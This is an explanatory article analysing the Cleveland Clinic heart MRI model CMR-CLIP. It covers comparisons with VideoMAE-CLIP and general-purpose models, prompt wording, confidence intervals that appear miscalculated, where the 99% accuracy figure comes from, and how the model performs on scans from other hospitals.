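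A referee objected that the first draft didn't compare CMR-CLIP with other heart MRI models, so the team built VideoMAE-CLIP. They first trained its video encoder on heart scans without any text, by having it fill in hidden parts of 64-frame sequences. They then trained the model to match scans with reports, using the same type of text encoder as in CMR-CLIP. The two models therefore differ mainly in their video encoders and in the data those encoders first trained on, which was captioned web videos for CMR-CLIP and heart scans for VideoMAE-CLIP.

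VideoMAE-CLIP is much harder to beat. In the zero-shot test, it scored higher than CMR-CLIP on four of the seven findings, and the averages were nearly the same, at 0.768 for VideoMAE-CLIP and 0.764 for CMR-CLIP. VideoMAE-CLIP was well ahead on hypertrophy and on weak pumping by the left ventricle, which are among the most common reasons to look at a heart scan.

CMR-CLIP's largest advantage was in detecting a widened aorta, the finding for which its images are least suitable. The developers told the referees that standard cine and LGE slices don't cover the aorta adequately and that doctors normally measure it with a separate 3D scan. CMR-CLIP may have picked up indirect signs, or parts of the aorta that happened to be in view. Without this finding, VideoMAE-CLIP would have the higher average, at 0.795 compared with 0.773 for CMR-CLIP.

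A model with a different design did equally well when trained on the same data. This suggests that most of CMR-CLIP's lead over the general-purpose models comes from training on heart scans and reports rather than from its design.

Yet the team told the referees that CMR-CLIP "consistently outperforms VideoMAE-CLIP across nearly all downstream tasks", including zero-shot classification. That is wrong for zero-shot classification of the seven findings at Cleveland Clinic, but closer to the truth for other tests. CMR-CLIP did better at finding matching reports, in most of the disease tests, and on four of the seven findings in the Florida cohort. With 32 labeled examples from Cleveland Clinic, it did better on five of the seven, with an average AUC of 0.845 against 0.822. The referee who had asked for the comparison accepted the reply.

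CMR-CLIP also seems to be less sensitive than the other models to small changes in its input. The team shifted, swapped, hid or left out some of the frames in an exam, then compared the change in the exam's embedding with the usual distance between two random exams. CMR-CLIP's embeddings changed the least, while VideoMAE-CLIP's changed a great deal. This stability could matter in practice because technicians don't position every slice in exactly the same way, but it doesn't make up for a lower score on an intact exam.

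### How much depends on the wording

In the paper's first draft, CMR-CLIP's AUC for enhancement was 0.551, barely better than guessing, and a referee said this raised doubts about the model's clinical reliability. The team then searched for patients without enhancement instead, using descriptions such as "There are no findings to suggest prior ischemic damage or an infiltrative process". The AUC on the same cohort rose to 0.680.

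The developers made the change because the first version counted any mention of enhancement as positive, which put large, obvious scars in the same category as faint, diffuse brightness. They said doctors report the absence of enhancement more consistently.

Even so, the new description raised the AUC by 0.129, more than the difference between CMR-CLIP and VideoMAE-CLIP on any of the seven findings. The team also changed the description after seeing the first score, then measured the improvement on the same cohort, so 0.680 may be somewhat too high. It would be safer to choose the wording with one group of patients and test it on another. As a partial check, the same descriptions had an AUC of 0.665 in the Florida cohort, so the improvement probably isn't limited to the patients in the original test.

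The new descriptions also sound like stock phrases from a heart MRI report. CMR-CLIP had probably trained on many sentences like them, while OpenAI CLIP and BiomedCLIP had not. Plainer wording might have suited those two models better, though it's hard to imagine it closing a gap this large.

Another referee asked the team to test how much the results change with synonyms, negations and small differences in wording, and to consider averaging over several descriptions. The team declined to run the sensitivity test because it could not be sure that synonyms from a language model would be medically correct, and it had no clinician with time to write them by hand. So it is unknown whether a doctor who typed "large left ventricle" would get the same results as the published test. Negation is especially worth testing because "enhancement" and "no enhancement" are nearly the same text with opposite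 meanings.

In the list that the team sent to the referees, one description of the aorta is "Aortic root is ecstatic". The published list has the correct word, "ectatic", which means widened. If the test used the misspelled version, CMR-CLIP's score for the aorta could be too low.

The same referee suggested checking the enhancement results against more carefully prepared labels. The team agreed this would be valuable but said it wasn't feasible because experts would have to reread the scans using a standard scheme.

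### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Each score in the published tables has a 95% confidence interval, a range that estimates how much the score might vary with a different sample of patients. The team calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws a random sample of studies from the test set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

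All four models were tested on the same patients, so their intervals should be roughly the same width. For weak pumping by the left ventricle, the AUC interval is 0.850–0.878 for VideoMAE-CLIP and 0.540–0.588 for OpenAI CLIP, but 0.793–0.794 for CMR-CLIP. Across the seven findings, CMR-CLIP's intervals are on average about a thirtieth as wide as VideoMAE-CLIP's. Intervals that narrow would normally require about 900 times as many patients, or roughly 2.5 million.

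Some of CMR-CLIP's intervals don't contain the scores they belong to. Its AUC for weak pumping by the right ventricle is 0.734, but its interval is 0.732–0.733. Its F1 score for the widened aorta is 0.275, but its interval is 0.276–0.278.

The team probably calculated the uncertainty in the average of the 1,000 resampled scores instead of the uncertainty in the score itself. That would make each interval narrower by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), which is very close to the difference in the table. It would also explain why an interval can exclude its own score, because the average of the resampled scores can differ slightly from the original. CMR-CLIP's intervals in the disease tests have normal widths, so the problem doesn't affect all of its results.

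One of VideoMAE-CLIP's intervals in the Florida results also doesn't contain the score it accompanies, but that looks like a copying error, since the same interval appears next to a different score in the Cleveland results. The referees' published comments don't mention any of these problems.

If CMR-CLIP's true intervals are about as wide as VideoMAE-CLIP's, only three of the seven differences between the two models are clear. VideoMAE-CLIP is better at detecting hypertrophy and weak pumping by the left ventricle, and CMR-CLIP is better at detecting a widened aorta. The other four could be due to chance. CMR-CLIP's lead over OpenAI CLIP and BiomedCLIP is much too large to be due to chance.

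### How current general-purpose models do

Other researchers have tested more recent general-purpose models on heart MRI. The broadest test is *CardioLens* (2026), from a group that includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Anzhen Hospital. It covers 24 models that can process both images and text, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote 13,494 questions and report-writing tasks from 585 patients' exams. They used private hospital records, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

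The easiest questions were about single findings, such as whether the heart wall was normal, thinned or thickened. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 49.8% on these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had about 45%. Lingshu-7B, a much smaller model with medical training, scored 58.5%. Diagnosis was harder, and most of the 24 models scored below 30%. Google's Gemma 4 31B often chose the most common disease category, assigning non-ischemic cardiomyopathy to 88% of patients with ischemic heart disease and 53% of those with normal hearts.

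The models normally got eight images per question about a single finding. When the researchers gave five open models 128 images instead, their F1 scores rose by at most 1.3 points, so the small number of images doesn't seem to explain the poor results. The researchers also trained a small neural network on the same questions, which had an F1 score of about 80%. It had the advantage of learning from this group's own answers, but its score shows that the images contain much of the necessary information.

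There are two reasons to be cautious about the figures for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. The researchers ran these three models on only 100 of the 585 patients, and the standard instructions required them to answer questions about findings with letters alone, without explaining their reasoning. Asking for an explanation, though, improved the F1 score of only one of the five open models the researchers tried it on and lowered the other four.

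*CardioLens* didn't include CMR-CLIP, and its F1 scores aren't comparable with the AUCs above. *Learning Where to Look* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares CMR-CLIP directly with general medical models. Guo, Chen and colleagues work mostly at the company United Imaging Intelligence and were testing a competing system of their own. They used balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It averages the share of patients with a finding whom the model identifies and the share of patients without it whom the model clears.

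Across six questions on the public ACDC scans, CMR-CLIP averaged 68.1%, while four general medical models averaged between 46.7% and 51.9%. On scans from a private cohort, CMR-CLIP averaged 66.5% or 67.5%, depending on how the researchers defined the correct answers, and none of the four averaged more than 51.9%.

This is the best independent support for the claim that CMR-CLIP beats general models, since Guo and colleagues had no reason to favor it. It led by 16 to 21 points on average, and by more on hypertrophy. But it didn't beat the general models on everything. When judging the size of the right ventricle in the ACDC scans, it scored 39.4%, well below chance. The four general models were also small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so they don't represent the best that general-purpose AI can do.

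Very low scores may understate how well general models read scans. In *CineMR*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 3,320 questions about cine images. MedGemma-4B got 7.0% right on the first try, Qwen3-VL-8B got 1.5%, and LLaVA-Med got none. On questions with only two possible answers, such as whether the left ventricle was enlarged, MedGemma-4B got 17.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B got 0.5%, while random guessing would get about half right. The models must often have failed to give an answer in the required form.

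General-purpose models also make real mistakes. *BAAI Cardiac Agent* (2026) compares a heart MRI system from the same Beijing academy with open models including Qwen3-VL-30B. It reports that the system avoided errors such as confusing one type of heart image with another and miscalculating the ejection fraction.

None of these tests includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable 5 models, and general-purpose AI has improved quickly since GPT-5. To find out whether CMR-CLIP is still ahead, someone would have to test it and the newest models on the same heart scans with the same questions.

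## Where does the 99% accuracy figure come from?

Cleveland Clinic announced that CMR-CLIP's accuracy was "as high as 99% for certain heart conditions". The figure comes from a supervised test, in which classifiers learned from 1,357 scans labeled with each patient's diagnosis and then sorted 582 others. The model's zero-shot accuracies were all much lower. The best supervised result was 98.6% (574 of 582 scans), for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The next best was 96.2%, so only one condition reached 99%, and only after rounding. Nakashima and colleagues had quoted 99.0% for the same disease in an earlier reply to the referees, so the press office may have used an old number.

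Becker's Hospital Review reported only one of the four accuracies, the 99%. Radiology Business and Narang gave all four. Both stressed that the model learned without manual labeling but didn't mention that the classifiers had needed labeled scans, so a reader could easily conclude that a system trained without labeled scans was right 98.6% of the time.

Nakashima and colleagues also ran a zero-shot test on the same four diseases. The number of errors here is calculated from the accuracies:

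| Disease | Zero-shot accuracy | Supervised accuracy | Errors in 582 scans | Zero-shot AUC | Supervised AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 85.2% | 98.6% | 86 → 8 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| Cardiac amyloidosis | 80.6% | 96.2% | 113 → 22 | 0.867 | 0.940 |
| Ischemic cardiomyopathy | 64.3% | 88.0% | 208 → 70 | 0.732 | 0.892 |
| Non-ischemic cardiomyopathy | 65.5% | 88.5% | 201 → 67 | 0.682 | 0.917 |

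Training the classifier on labels eliminated about two thirds of the errors for ischemic and non-ischemic cardiomyopathy, and more than that for the other two diseases. Some of that improvement comes from a better cutoff between "yes" and "no". In the zero-shot test for amyloidosis, CMR-CLIP ranked patients fairly well but gave far too many false positives. For non-ischemic cardiomyopathy, the ranking was poor before the classifier was trained on labels. Doctors diagnose that disease partly by ruling out others, which is hard to express in a short description. The supplementary list of descriptions covers the seven findings but not the four diseases, so it's unclear how much the wording lowered the zero-shot scores.

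### Who decided what each patient had

The four accuracies probably measure how well CMR-CLIP matched the final diagnoses in patients' medical records. Nakashima and colleagues told the referees that the labels were these diagnoses, and their account is more detailed than Cleveland Clinic's. On its site for doctors, the clinic said the model achieved the accuracies "using expert readers as the standard", which would mean it was only matching what a specialist had concluded from the same scan.

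The difference matters most for amyloidosis, where the label required a biopsy or a positive nuclear scan, so a model can't score well just by repeating a reader's mistake. The images also usually contain enough information for the diagnosis. *Diagnostic value of cardiovascular magnetic resonance in comparison to endomyocardial biopsy* covers 160 patients in Germany with heart failure symptoms and an unexplained thick left ventricle. Of the 120 whose biopsies showed amyloidosis, 114 had a characteristic pattern on their LGE images, compared with 1 of the 40 others.

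The labels for hypertrophic and ischemic cardiomyopathy depend partly on the MRI scan itself, so the classifier can get many answers right by detecting what doctors already measured. This may be one reason every model in the supervised test had a higher AUC on hypertrophic cardiomyopathy than on the other three diseases.

The strict definitions also exclude some of the patients who are hardest to classify. A man with a scar from a heart attack and an ejection fraction of 45% would not count as having ischemic cardiomyopathy, because the cutoff is 40%. Everyone in the cohort had one of four heart muscle diseases, so the 98.6% measures how well the model separates hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from the other three. It doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly diagnose the disease in people whose hearts are healthy or thickened by years of high blood pressure.

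Healthy hearts can be hard to recognize. *Development of an automated, reliable, and clinically meaningful artificial intelligence (AI) tool* (2026) tested another team's supervised models on 1,067 patients. The AUC was 0.959 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 0.966 for amyloidosis, but only 0.872 for normal hearts.

### What 96.2% means for amyloidosis

The supplementary tables don't give the number of amyloidosis patients among the 582, but the scores narrow it down. An accuracy of 96.2% means 22 errors. The F1 score was 0.686, and F1 can also be written as:

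F1 = (2 × patients found) ÷ (2 × patients found + errors)

With 22 errors, 0.686 is only possible if 24 patients were found, since 48 / 70 = 0.686. The same calculation shows that CMR-CLIP found 30 patients in the zero-shot test, so the cohort must contain at least 30. VideoMAE-CLIP found 21 patients and made 20 errors, so the cohort can't contain more than 41, even if every error was a missed patient.

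There were therefore between 30 and 41 patients with the disease, and CMR-CLIP with its trained classifier found 24 of them, or 59% to 80%. If there were 30, it missed 6 and raised 16 false alarms, and if there were 41, it missed 17 and raised 5 false alarms. So an accuracy of 96.2% is a poor guide to how many patients with the disease it would miss.

Here are all the models in the supervised test, with the last two columns calculated in the same way:

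| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Patients found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" (hypothetical) | 93.0–94.8% | 0 | 0 | 30–41 |
| Frozen in Time | 93.1% | 0.130 | 3 | 40 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93.0% | 0.349 | 11 | 41 |
| BiomedCLIP | 94.3% | 0.441 | 13 | 33 |
| Amyloid-Targeted | 95.4% | 0.597 | 20 | 27 |
| VideoMAE-CLIP | 96.6% | 0.677 | 21 | 20 |
| CMR-CLIP | 96.2% | 0.686 | 24 | 22 |

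Frozen in Time, a model trained on captioned web videos, was 93.1% accurate but found only 3 patients with amyloidosis. CMR-CLIP found eight times as many, but its accuracy was only about three percentage points higher. The gap is so small because at least 93% of the patients did not have amyloidosis.

According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Tool Improves Accuracy of Diagnosing Cardiac Amyloidosis on MRI*, studies have found a median delay of 2.6 to 3.4 years between the first symptoms of cardiac amyloidosis and its diagnosis. Doctors misdiagnose a third to a half of patients, most often with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which needs different treatment. A hospital might therefore reasonably lower the model's cutoff to find more of these patients, even though this would cause more false alarms.

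A referee suggested a decision curve analysis, which estimates whether acting on a model's answers would do more good than harm at different cutoffs. Nakashima and colleagues agreed it would be valuable but said it was outside the scope of the paper, because decisions based on imaging depend on many factors. They added calibration curves, which show, for example, whether a disease is present in about 80% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 80%.

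### What the other models did with the same labels

The supervised test is a fairer comparison than the zero-shot one, because every model got the same labeled scans. These are the accuracies for the other three diseases, from Nakashima and colleagues:

| Model | Hypertrophic | Ischemic | Non-ischemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in Time | 90.7% | 74.6% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 91.9% | 76.8% | 73.0% |
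| BiomedCLIP | 92.6% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| VideoMAE-CLIP | **98.8%** | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Amyloid-Targeted | 98.1% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| CMR-CLIP | 98.6% | **88.0%** | **88.5%** |

On hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the disease behind the 99% figure, CMR-CLIP made 8 errors, VideoMAE-CLIP made 7, and BiomedCLIP made 43. BiomedCLIP was 92.6% accurate, while always answering "no" would give about 84% or 85%, so it had clearly learned something from the labels.

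BiomedCLIP's results also show how zero-shot tests can make a general model look worse than it is. Its AUC for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy was 0.356 in the zero-shot test, well below chance, but 0.963 with labels. Its embeddings must already have contained a lot of information about thick heart walls, but it couldn't connect that information with a written description. A hospital that already has a thousand labeled scans would gain less from CMR-CLIP than the zero-shot results suggest, at least for this disease.

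CMR-CLIP has a much clearer lead on the two diseases that get less attention. It made 70 errors on ischemic cardiomyopathy, compared with 135 for VideoMAE-CLIP, and 67 on non-ischemic cardiomyopathy, compared with 143. The confidence intervals for these accuracies don't overlap. Training on heart scans and reports can't explain the gap by itself, because both models had that training.

One possible explanation is that CMR-CLIP captures patterns of scarring better. Doctors rely heavily on the LGE images to tell whether poor blood supply damaged a heart, and CMR-CLIP also scored slightly higher than VideoMAE-CLIP when searching for enhancement. The developers made a similar argument to the referees, saying the disease results showed that the model had learned different patterns of enhancement, even though it was weak at the simpler task of detecting any enhancement. They also said that the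 AUC was above 0.9 for every disease, but the published figure for ischemic cardiomyopathy is 0.892.

### The model built for amyloidosis

The Amyloid-Targeted model in these tables is an earlier project from the same hospital, which Cockrum, Nakashima and colleagues described in JACC: Cardiovascular Imaging. Like CMR-CLIP, it uses a transformer, but it learned from confirmed diagnoses instead of reports. CRTonline reported that the team used data from 807 patients who had an MRI for suspected hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or infiltrative disease, in which foreign material builds up in the heart muscle. Of these, 252 had amyloidosis, 290 had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 265 had neither. The team trained the model on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

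In that test, its accuracy was 84.1% and its AUC was 0.954. On CMR-CLIP's disease cohort, its accuracy for amyloidosis rose to 95.4%, but its AUC fell slightly to 0.930, so the model had not become better at recognizing the disease. High accuracy is easier to reach when few patients have a disease, and 5% to 7% of patients in the CMR-CLIP test had amyloidosis, compared with about 31% in the model's own study. The original model also had to choose among three categories, which may account for part of the difference.

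The model's accuracy also depended on how difficult the cases were. It was right about 55 of 61 patients whose doctors had diagnosed amyloidosis with moderate or high confidence, but only 22 of 36 whose reports were uncertain, wrong or didn't mention the disease. When the team removed 12 of those 36 studies, for reasons such as poor image quality or a second disease, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 79.1%. Doctors who wanted help with uncertain diagnoses would mostly use the tool on cases like these, and a single accuracy figure for a whole cohort doesn't show how much harder they are.

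CMR-CLIP found four more amyloidosis patients than this specialized model and made five fewer errors. With so few patients, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap almost entirely. Still, equaling a model built for one disease is a good result for a system that can be adapted to many.

The specialized model also did surprisingly well on diseases it wasn't designed for, beating VideoMAE-CLIP on both ischemic and non-ischemic cardiomyopathy even though it had learned from only a few hundred labeled patients. For some tasks, then, careful diagnoses of a small group may be as useful for training as thousands of reports.

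Nakashima and colleagues told the referees that the average AUC was 0.967 for CMR-CLIP and 0.931 for the specialized model, but the published results for the four diseases average 0.937 and 0.918, a gap about half as large. Also, 501 of the 807 studies belong to the cohort the team used to draw CMR-CLIP's disease tests. The developers said they did not use the overlapping studies for validation. If any had ended up among the 582 test scans, the specialized model could have had an advantage because it had already been exposed to those patients' data.

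### Is one example worth 32?

Cleveland Clinic's claim about a single labeled example holds on average. The announcement's own wording was that CMR-CLIP "could often match" systems that needed dozens, though Narang left out the "often". The results for each finding, from Nakashima and colleagues, show where the claim holds. These are AUCs for the held-out studies from Cleveland Clinic's main cohort:

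| Finding | CMR-CLIP, 1 example | VideoMAE-CLIP, 1 example | OpenAI CLIP, 32 examples | BiomedCLIP, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle pumps weakly | 0.714 | **0.732** | 0.585 | 0.649 |
| Right ventricle pumps weakly | 0.639 | **0.668** | 0.630 | 0.663 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.698 | **0.701** | 0.637 | 0.672 |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 0.642 | 0.618 | **0.670** | 0.661 |
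| Thickened left ventricle | 0.720 | **0.743** | 0.621 | 0.595 |
| Enhancement on LGE images | **0.589** | 0.571 | 0.549 | 0.575 |
| Widened aorta | 0.574 | 0.547 | 0.576 | **0.602** |

With one example, CMR-CLIP beat both general models on four of the seven findings, so "often" is a fair description. It did worse than both on the enlarged right ventricle and the widened aorta, and scored between them on weak pumping by the right ventricle.

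But the general models performed poorly. Even with 32 examples, neither had an AUC above 0.672 for any finding, so a system can match them and still be of little use to a doctor. The same claim holds for VideoMAE-CLIP, which also beat both general models on four findings with one example and had the same average AUC as CMR-CLIP, 0.654.

Judging by the F1 scores, the three findings on which CMR-CLIP fell short also appear to be the rarest of the seven. That weakens the claim for rare conditions, where it would be most valuable because hospitals have the most trouble collecting examples of them. The supplementary tables contain no few-shot results for the four diseases.

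More examples help a great deal with some findings and much less with others. Here is CMR-CLIP's AUC for an easy finding and a hard one, starting with the zero-shot score:

| Finding | Description only | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle pumps weakly | 0.794 | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.934 |
| Widened aorta | 0.709 | 0.574 | 0.591 | 0.617 | 0.657 | 0.707 | 0.729 |

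For weak pumping, four examples worked better than the written description, and eight brought the AUC close to 0.9. For the aorta, 16 examples worked only about as well as the description, and the score with 32 was lower than the score for weak pumping with two.

A referee thought a similar gap in the first draft might mean the model was unstable. Nakashima and colleagues replied that the main problem was the images, which barely cover the aorta. Doctors do comment on its size in their reports, but they often judge it from localizers, quick scans used to position the later ones, which CMR-CLIP doesn't get. The developers also warned that these comments, which supply the labels the model has to predict, aren't necessarily accurate. With 32 examples, the model still made roughly five errors for every widened aorta it found, as calculated from its average accuracy and F1 score.

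## Does it work on scans from other hospitals?

The 98.6% and the other three disease accuracies come from Cleveland Clinic's own patients, and medical AI often does worse at hospitals that didn't supply its training data. *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (2025) attributes this largely to differences in scanners, scanning protocols and patients. Scanners from different manufacturers produce images that differ slightly in brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise, and a model can mistake these for differences in anatomy. In a competition to outline the parts of the heart, described in *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models* (2026), models that scored 93% for overlap with the correct outlines on scans from one center scored 88% on scans from several centers and manufacturers.

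Reporting habits matter too. If doctors at one hospital call a ventricle "mildly enlarged" and doctors at another call it normal, a model trained on the first hospital's reports will seem to make mistakes at the second.

*BAAI Cardiac Agent* reports a large drop in accuracy on heart MRI scans from another hospital. The system sorts patients into those with normal hearts, ischemic heart disease and non-ischemic cardiomyopathy. It correctly classified 85.8% of 365 test patients at the Beijing hospital where it was trained, but only 72.4% of 275 patients at a hospital in Henan province. Its F1 score for ischemic disease fell from 0.860 to 0.582.

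About a third of that drop comes from the change in patients, not from the system reading scans less accurately. Ischemic disease affected 44% of the test patients in Beijing and 18% in Henan, and F1 falls when a disease is rarer because false alarms make up more of the positive results. If the system had kept its Beijing rates of detection and false alarms, its F1 score in Henan would have been about 0.77 (calculated).

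### The two outside tests

The first outside test of CMR-CLIP used 428 studies from Cleveland Clinic Florida. According to the *Peer Review File*, this site shares no readers, scanner vendors or patient population with the training site. All 428 scans came from Siemens scanners, while 2,726 of the 2,758 scans in the main test set came from Philips scanners. The other 32 came from Siemens scanners, so the training data probably included a hundred or so Siemens scans, but nearly all of it came from Philips scanners.

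The Florida scans are a less independent test than scans from an unrelated hospital would be. Sites in one health system may share scanning protocols or ways of writing reports, and the published documents don't show how much these two sites have in common.

The second test used ACDC, a public dataset from Dijon. CREATIS's *Databases*, a page from the French imaging laboratory that distributes the data, describes 150 patients in five equal groups. The scans came from two Siemens machines and contain only short-axis cine films, so CMR-CLIP had no four-chamber views or LGE images to analyze. The team added the Florida test after a referee objected to this limitation.

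Cleveland Clinic's site for doctors describes these two tests and then immediately lists the four disease accuracies, including the 98.6%, so a reader could easily mistake those accuracies for results from Florida and Dijon. The published Florida results cover only the seven findings, such as an enlarged ventricle, not the four diseases.

### What changed in Florida

These are the zero-shot results from Nakashima and colleagues, with the Cleveland score first and the Florida score second. The averages are calculated.

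| Finding | CMR-CLIP AUC | VideoMAE-CLIP AUC | CMR-CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle pumps weakly | 0.794 → 0.799 | 0.863 → 0.777 | 73.3% → 71.5% |
| Right ventricle pumps weakly | 0.734 → 0.726 | 0.749 → 0.605 | 68.7% → 35.5% |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.806 → 0.733 | 0.825 → 0.674 | 73.5% → 75.2% |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 0.775 → 0.809 | 0.753 → 0.673 | 69.9% → 45.3% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.849 → 0.836 | 0.928 → 0.839 | 77.0% → 55.6% |
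| Enhancement on LGE images | 0.680 → 0.665 | 0.651 → 0.669 | 63.6% → 64.5% |
| Widened aorta | 0.709 → 0.594 | 0.608 → 0.602 | 65.8% → 37.6% |
| Average | 0.764 → 0.737 | 0.768 → 0.691 | 70.3% → 55.0% |

CMR-CLIP's average AUC fell by 0.027 on scans from outside the training hospital, compared with 0.077 for VideoMAE-CLIP. The two models performed equally well on scans from Cleveland, so CMR-CLIP's advantage appears only on the outside scans. OpenAI CLIP and BiomedCLIP both averaged 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

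Most of CMR-CLIP's advantage over VideoMAE-CLIP comes from the two right ventricle findings, where it led by 0.121 and 0.136. These gaps are probably too large to be chance. VideoMAE-CLIP led on three other findings, each by less than 0.01. CMR-CLIP also kept its lead in matching scans with reports.

This is the best evidence that CMR-CLIP's design matters as well as its training data. A hospital choosing between two models that perform equally well in Cleveland would want the one whose performance drops less on scans from other hospitals.

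### Why accuracy fell when the ranking held

The accuracies are much less reassuring. For weak pumping by the right ventricle, the AUC hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 68.7% to 35.5%. Answering "no" for every patient would have been at least 66% accurate. The published scores imply that CMR-CLIP correctly flagged 65 patients and correctly cleared only 87. At least 198 of its 276 errors were false alarms.

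Accuracy can fall while AUC holds if the cutoff between "yes" and "no" no longer suits the scores. Suppose a model scores two sick and three healthy patients at its home hospital, and a cutoff of 0.30 sorts them all correctly. At another hospital, a difference in the images adds 0.08 to every score:

| | Sick patients | Healthy patients | AUC | Accuracy with a cutoff of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
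| Home hospital | 0.36, 0.32 | 0.27, 0.24, 0.20 | 1.0 | 100% |
| New hospital | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.28 | 1.0 | 60% |

The sick patients still have the highest scores, so the ranking is perfect. But two healthy patients now score above the 0.30 cutoff, so the model wrongly flags them as sick. Raising the cutoff to 0.38 would make the model right about everyone again.

Something similar probably happened in Florida. The published documents don't state how the team set its zero-shot cutoffs, but reusing cutoffs from Cleveland would explain the pattern. The other models' accuracies shifted too. OpenAI CLIP's accuracy ranged from 46% to 55% across the seven findings in Cleveland, and from 22% to 63% in Florida.

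A cutoff can also end up too high, and accuracy may not reveal this. CMR-CLIP's accuracy in detecting an enlarged left ventricle rose slightly in Florida, to 75.2%. But it found only 31 of the patients who had one, while VideoMAE-CLIP found 68 (both counts are calculated). CMR-CLIP therefore missed more than half of the patients with the condition.

Citing only AUCs, the developers told the referees that the Florida results showed "resilience to domain shift", meaning that the model copes with unfamiliar data. This claim is fair for how the model ranks patients on most findings, but a doctor who used it with these cutoffs would get far too many false alarms for some findings and miss many patients who had others.

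### What a hospital could do about it

A hospital could correct the cutoffs by running CMR-CLIP on some of its own past scans, comparing the scores with the known answers and choosing new cutoffs. This simple form of recalibration leaves the model unchanged. The hospital would need enough patients with each finding, which is harder when the finding is rare. If one patient in ten has an enlarged right ventricle, 200 scans would include only about 20 examples.

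The few-shot results suggest how much a better cutoff could help. With 32 labeled examples, CMR-CLIP's AUC in Florida for weak pumping by the right ventricle was 0.746, only slightly higher than with a written description, but its accuracy nearly doubled to 69.1%.

However, a new cutoff can't fix a poor ranking. CMR-CLIP's AUC for a widened aorta was 0.594 in Florida, so any cutoff would either miss many patients or cause many false alarms. In such cases a hospital may have to retrain part of the model, and even that may not be enough. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review of AI for detecting tears in the aorta, describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and rose only to 0.74 after further training on local data.

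Hospitals may also want reliable probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers increasingly report calibration alongside AUC. Nakashima and colleagues' calibration curves cover only the supervised disease test, not the zero-shot tests or the Florida data.

### Labeled examples helped less in Florida

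With 32 labeled examples, CMR-CLIP's average AUC fell from 0.845 in Cleveland to 0.742 in Florida, nearly four times the zero-shot drop. The developers nonetheless described the drop in Florida as small for both zero-shot and few-shot tests. The largest drop was for an enlarged left ventricle, from 0.911 to 0.673. Zero-shot classification from a written description scored higher for that condition in Florida, at 0.733.

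Averaged over all seven findings, 32 examples were barely more useful in Florida than a description (0.742 against 0.737). One possible reason is that the examples came from Cleveland. The supplementary tables don't give their source, but BiomedCLIP's results suggest this. Its AUC for weak pumping by the right ventricle fell from 0.496 with one example to 0.466 with 32. More examples from Florida should have helped it, or at least done no harm, but examples from Cleveland could have taught it patterns that don't hold in Florida.

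If that explanation is right, a hospital that labeled 32 of its own scans might do better than these results suggest. CMR-CLIP still had a higher AUC than VideoMAE-CLIP on all seven findings in this test, and the two general models stayed close to chance.

### The scans from Dijon

The ACDC test was very small. All the accuracies are multiples of 2.5%, or one fortieth, which implies that the team tested 40 patients. The official test set has 50, according to CREATIS, so the team must have divided the data differently. These are the AUCs:

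| Group | CMR-CLIP, zero-shot | VideoMAE-CLIP, zero-shot | CMR-CLIP, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated cardiomyopathy (enlarged, weak left ventricle) | 0.981 | 0.740 | 0.934 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 0.980 | 0.793 | 0.997 |
| Past heart attack | 0.632 | 0.304 | 0.985 |
| Abnormal right ventricle | 0.819 | 0.686 | 0.995 |
| Normal heart | 0.866 | 0.792 | 0.987 |

On the ACDC dataset, CMR-CLIP beat VideoMAE-CLIP on every group and did very well on dilated and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, even without most of its usual images. But ACDC's categories are clearer than those in ordinary practice. Its patients with dilated cardiomyopathy had ejection fractions below 40%, while CREATIS's *Classification rules* require more than 55% for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which leaves out many borderline cases.

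CMR-CLIP's weak result was for past heart attacks. The published scores imply that only 6 of the 40 patients had had one. In the zero-shot test, CMR-CLIP identified 3 of them and wrongly flagged 10 other patients. BiomedCLIP had a higher AUC, at 0.745, though with only six such patients the difference could easily be due to chance.

The model may have scored poorly because a heart attack can leave the left ventricle enlarged and weak, much like dilated cardiomyopathy. Under the ACDC rules, such a patient belongs in the heart attack group if only some segments of the wall move abnormally. LGE images would normally show the scar, but ACDC doesn't include any. If the team used only the middle slice of each heart, as in training, the model would also have missed abnormal movement elsewhere in the wall.

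With labeled training scans, CMR-CLIP's AUC for past heart attacks rose to 0.985, but it still found only 3 of the 6 patients. It raised no false alarms, which suggests the cutoff was too high. The specialized amyloidosis model had a slightly lower AUC, 0.961, but found 5 of the 6 with one false alarm.

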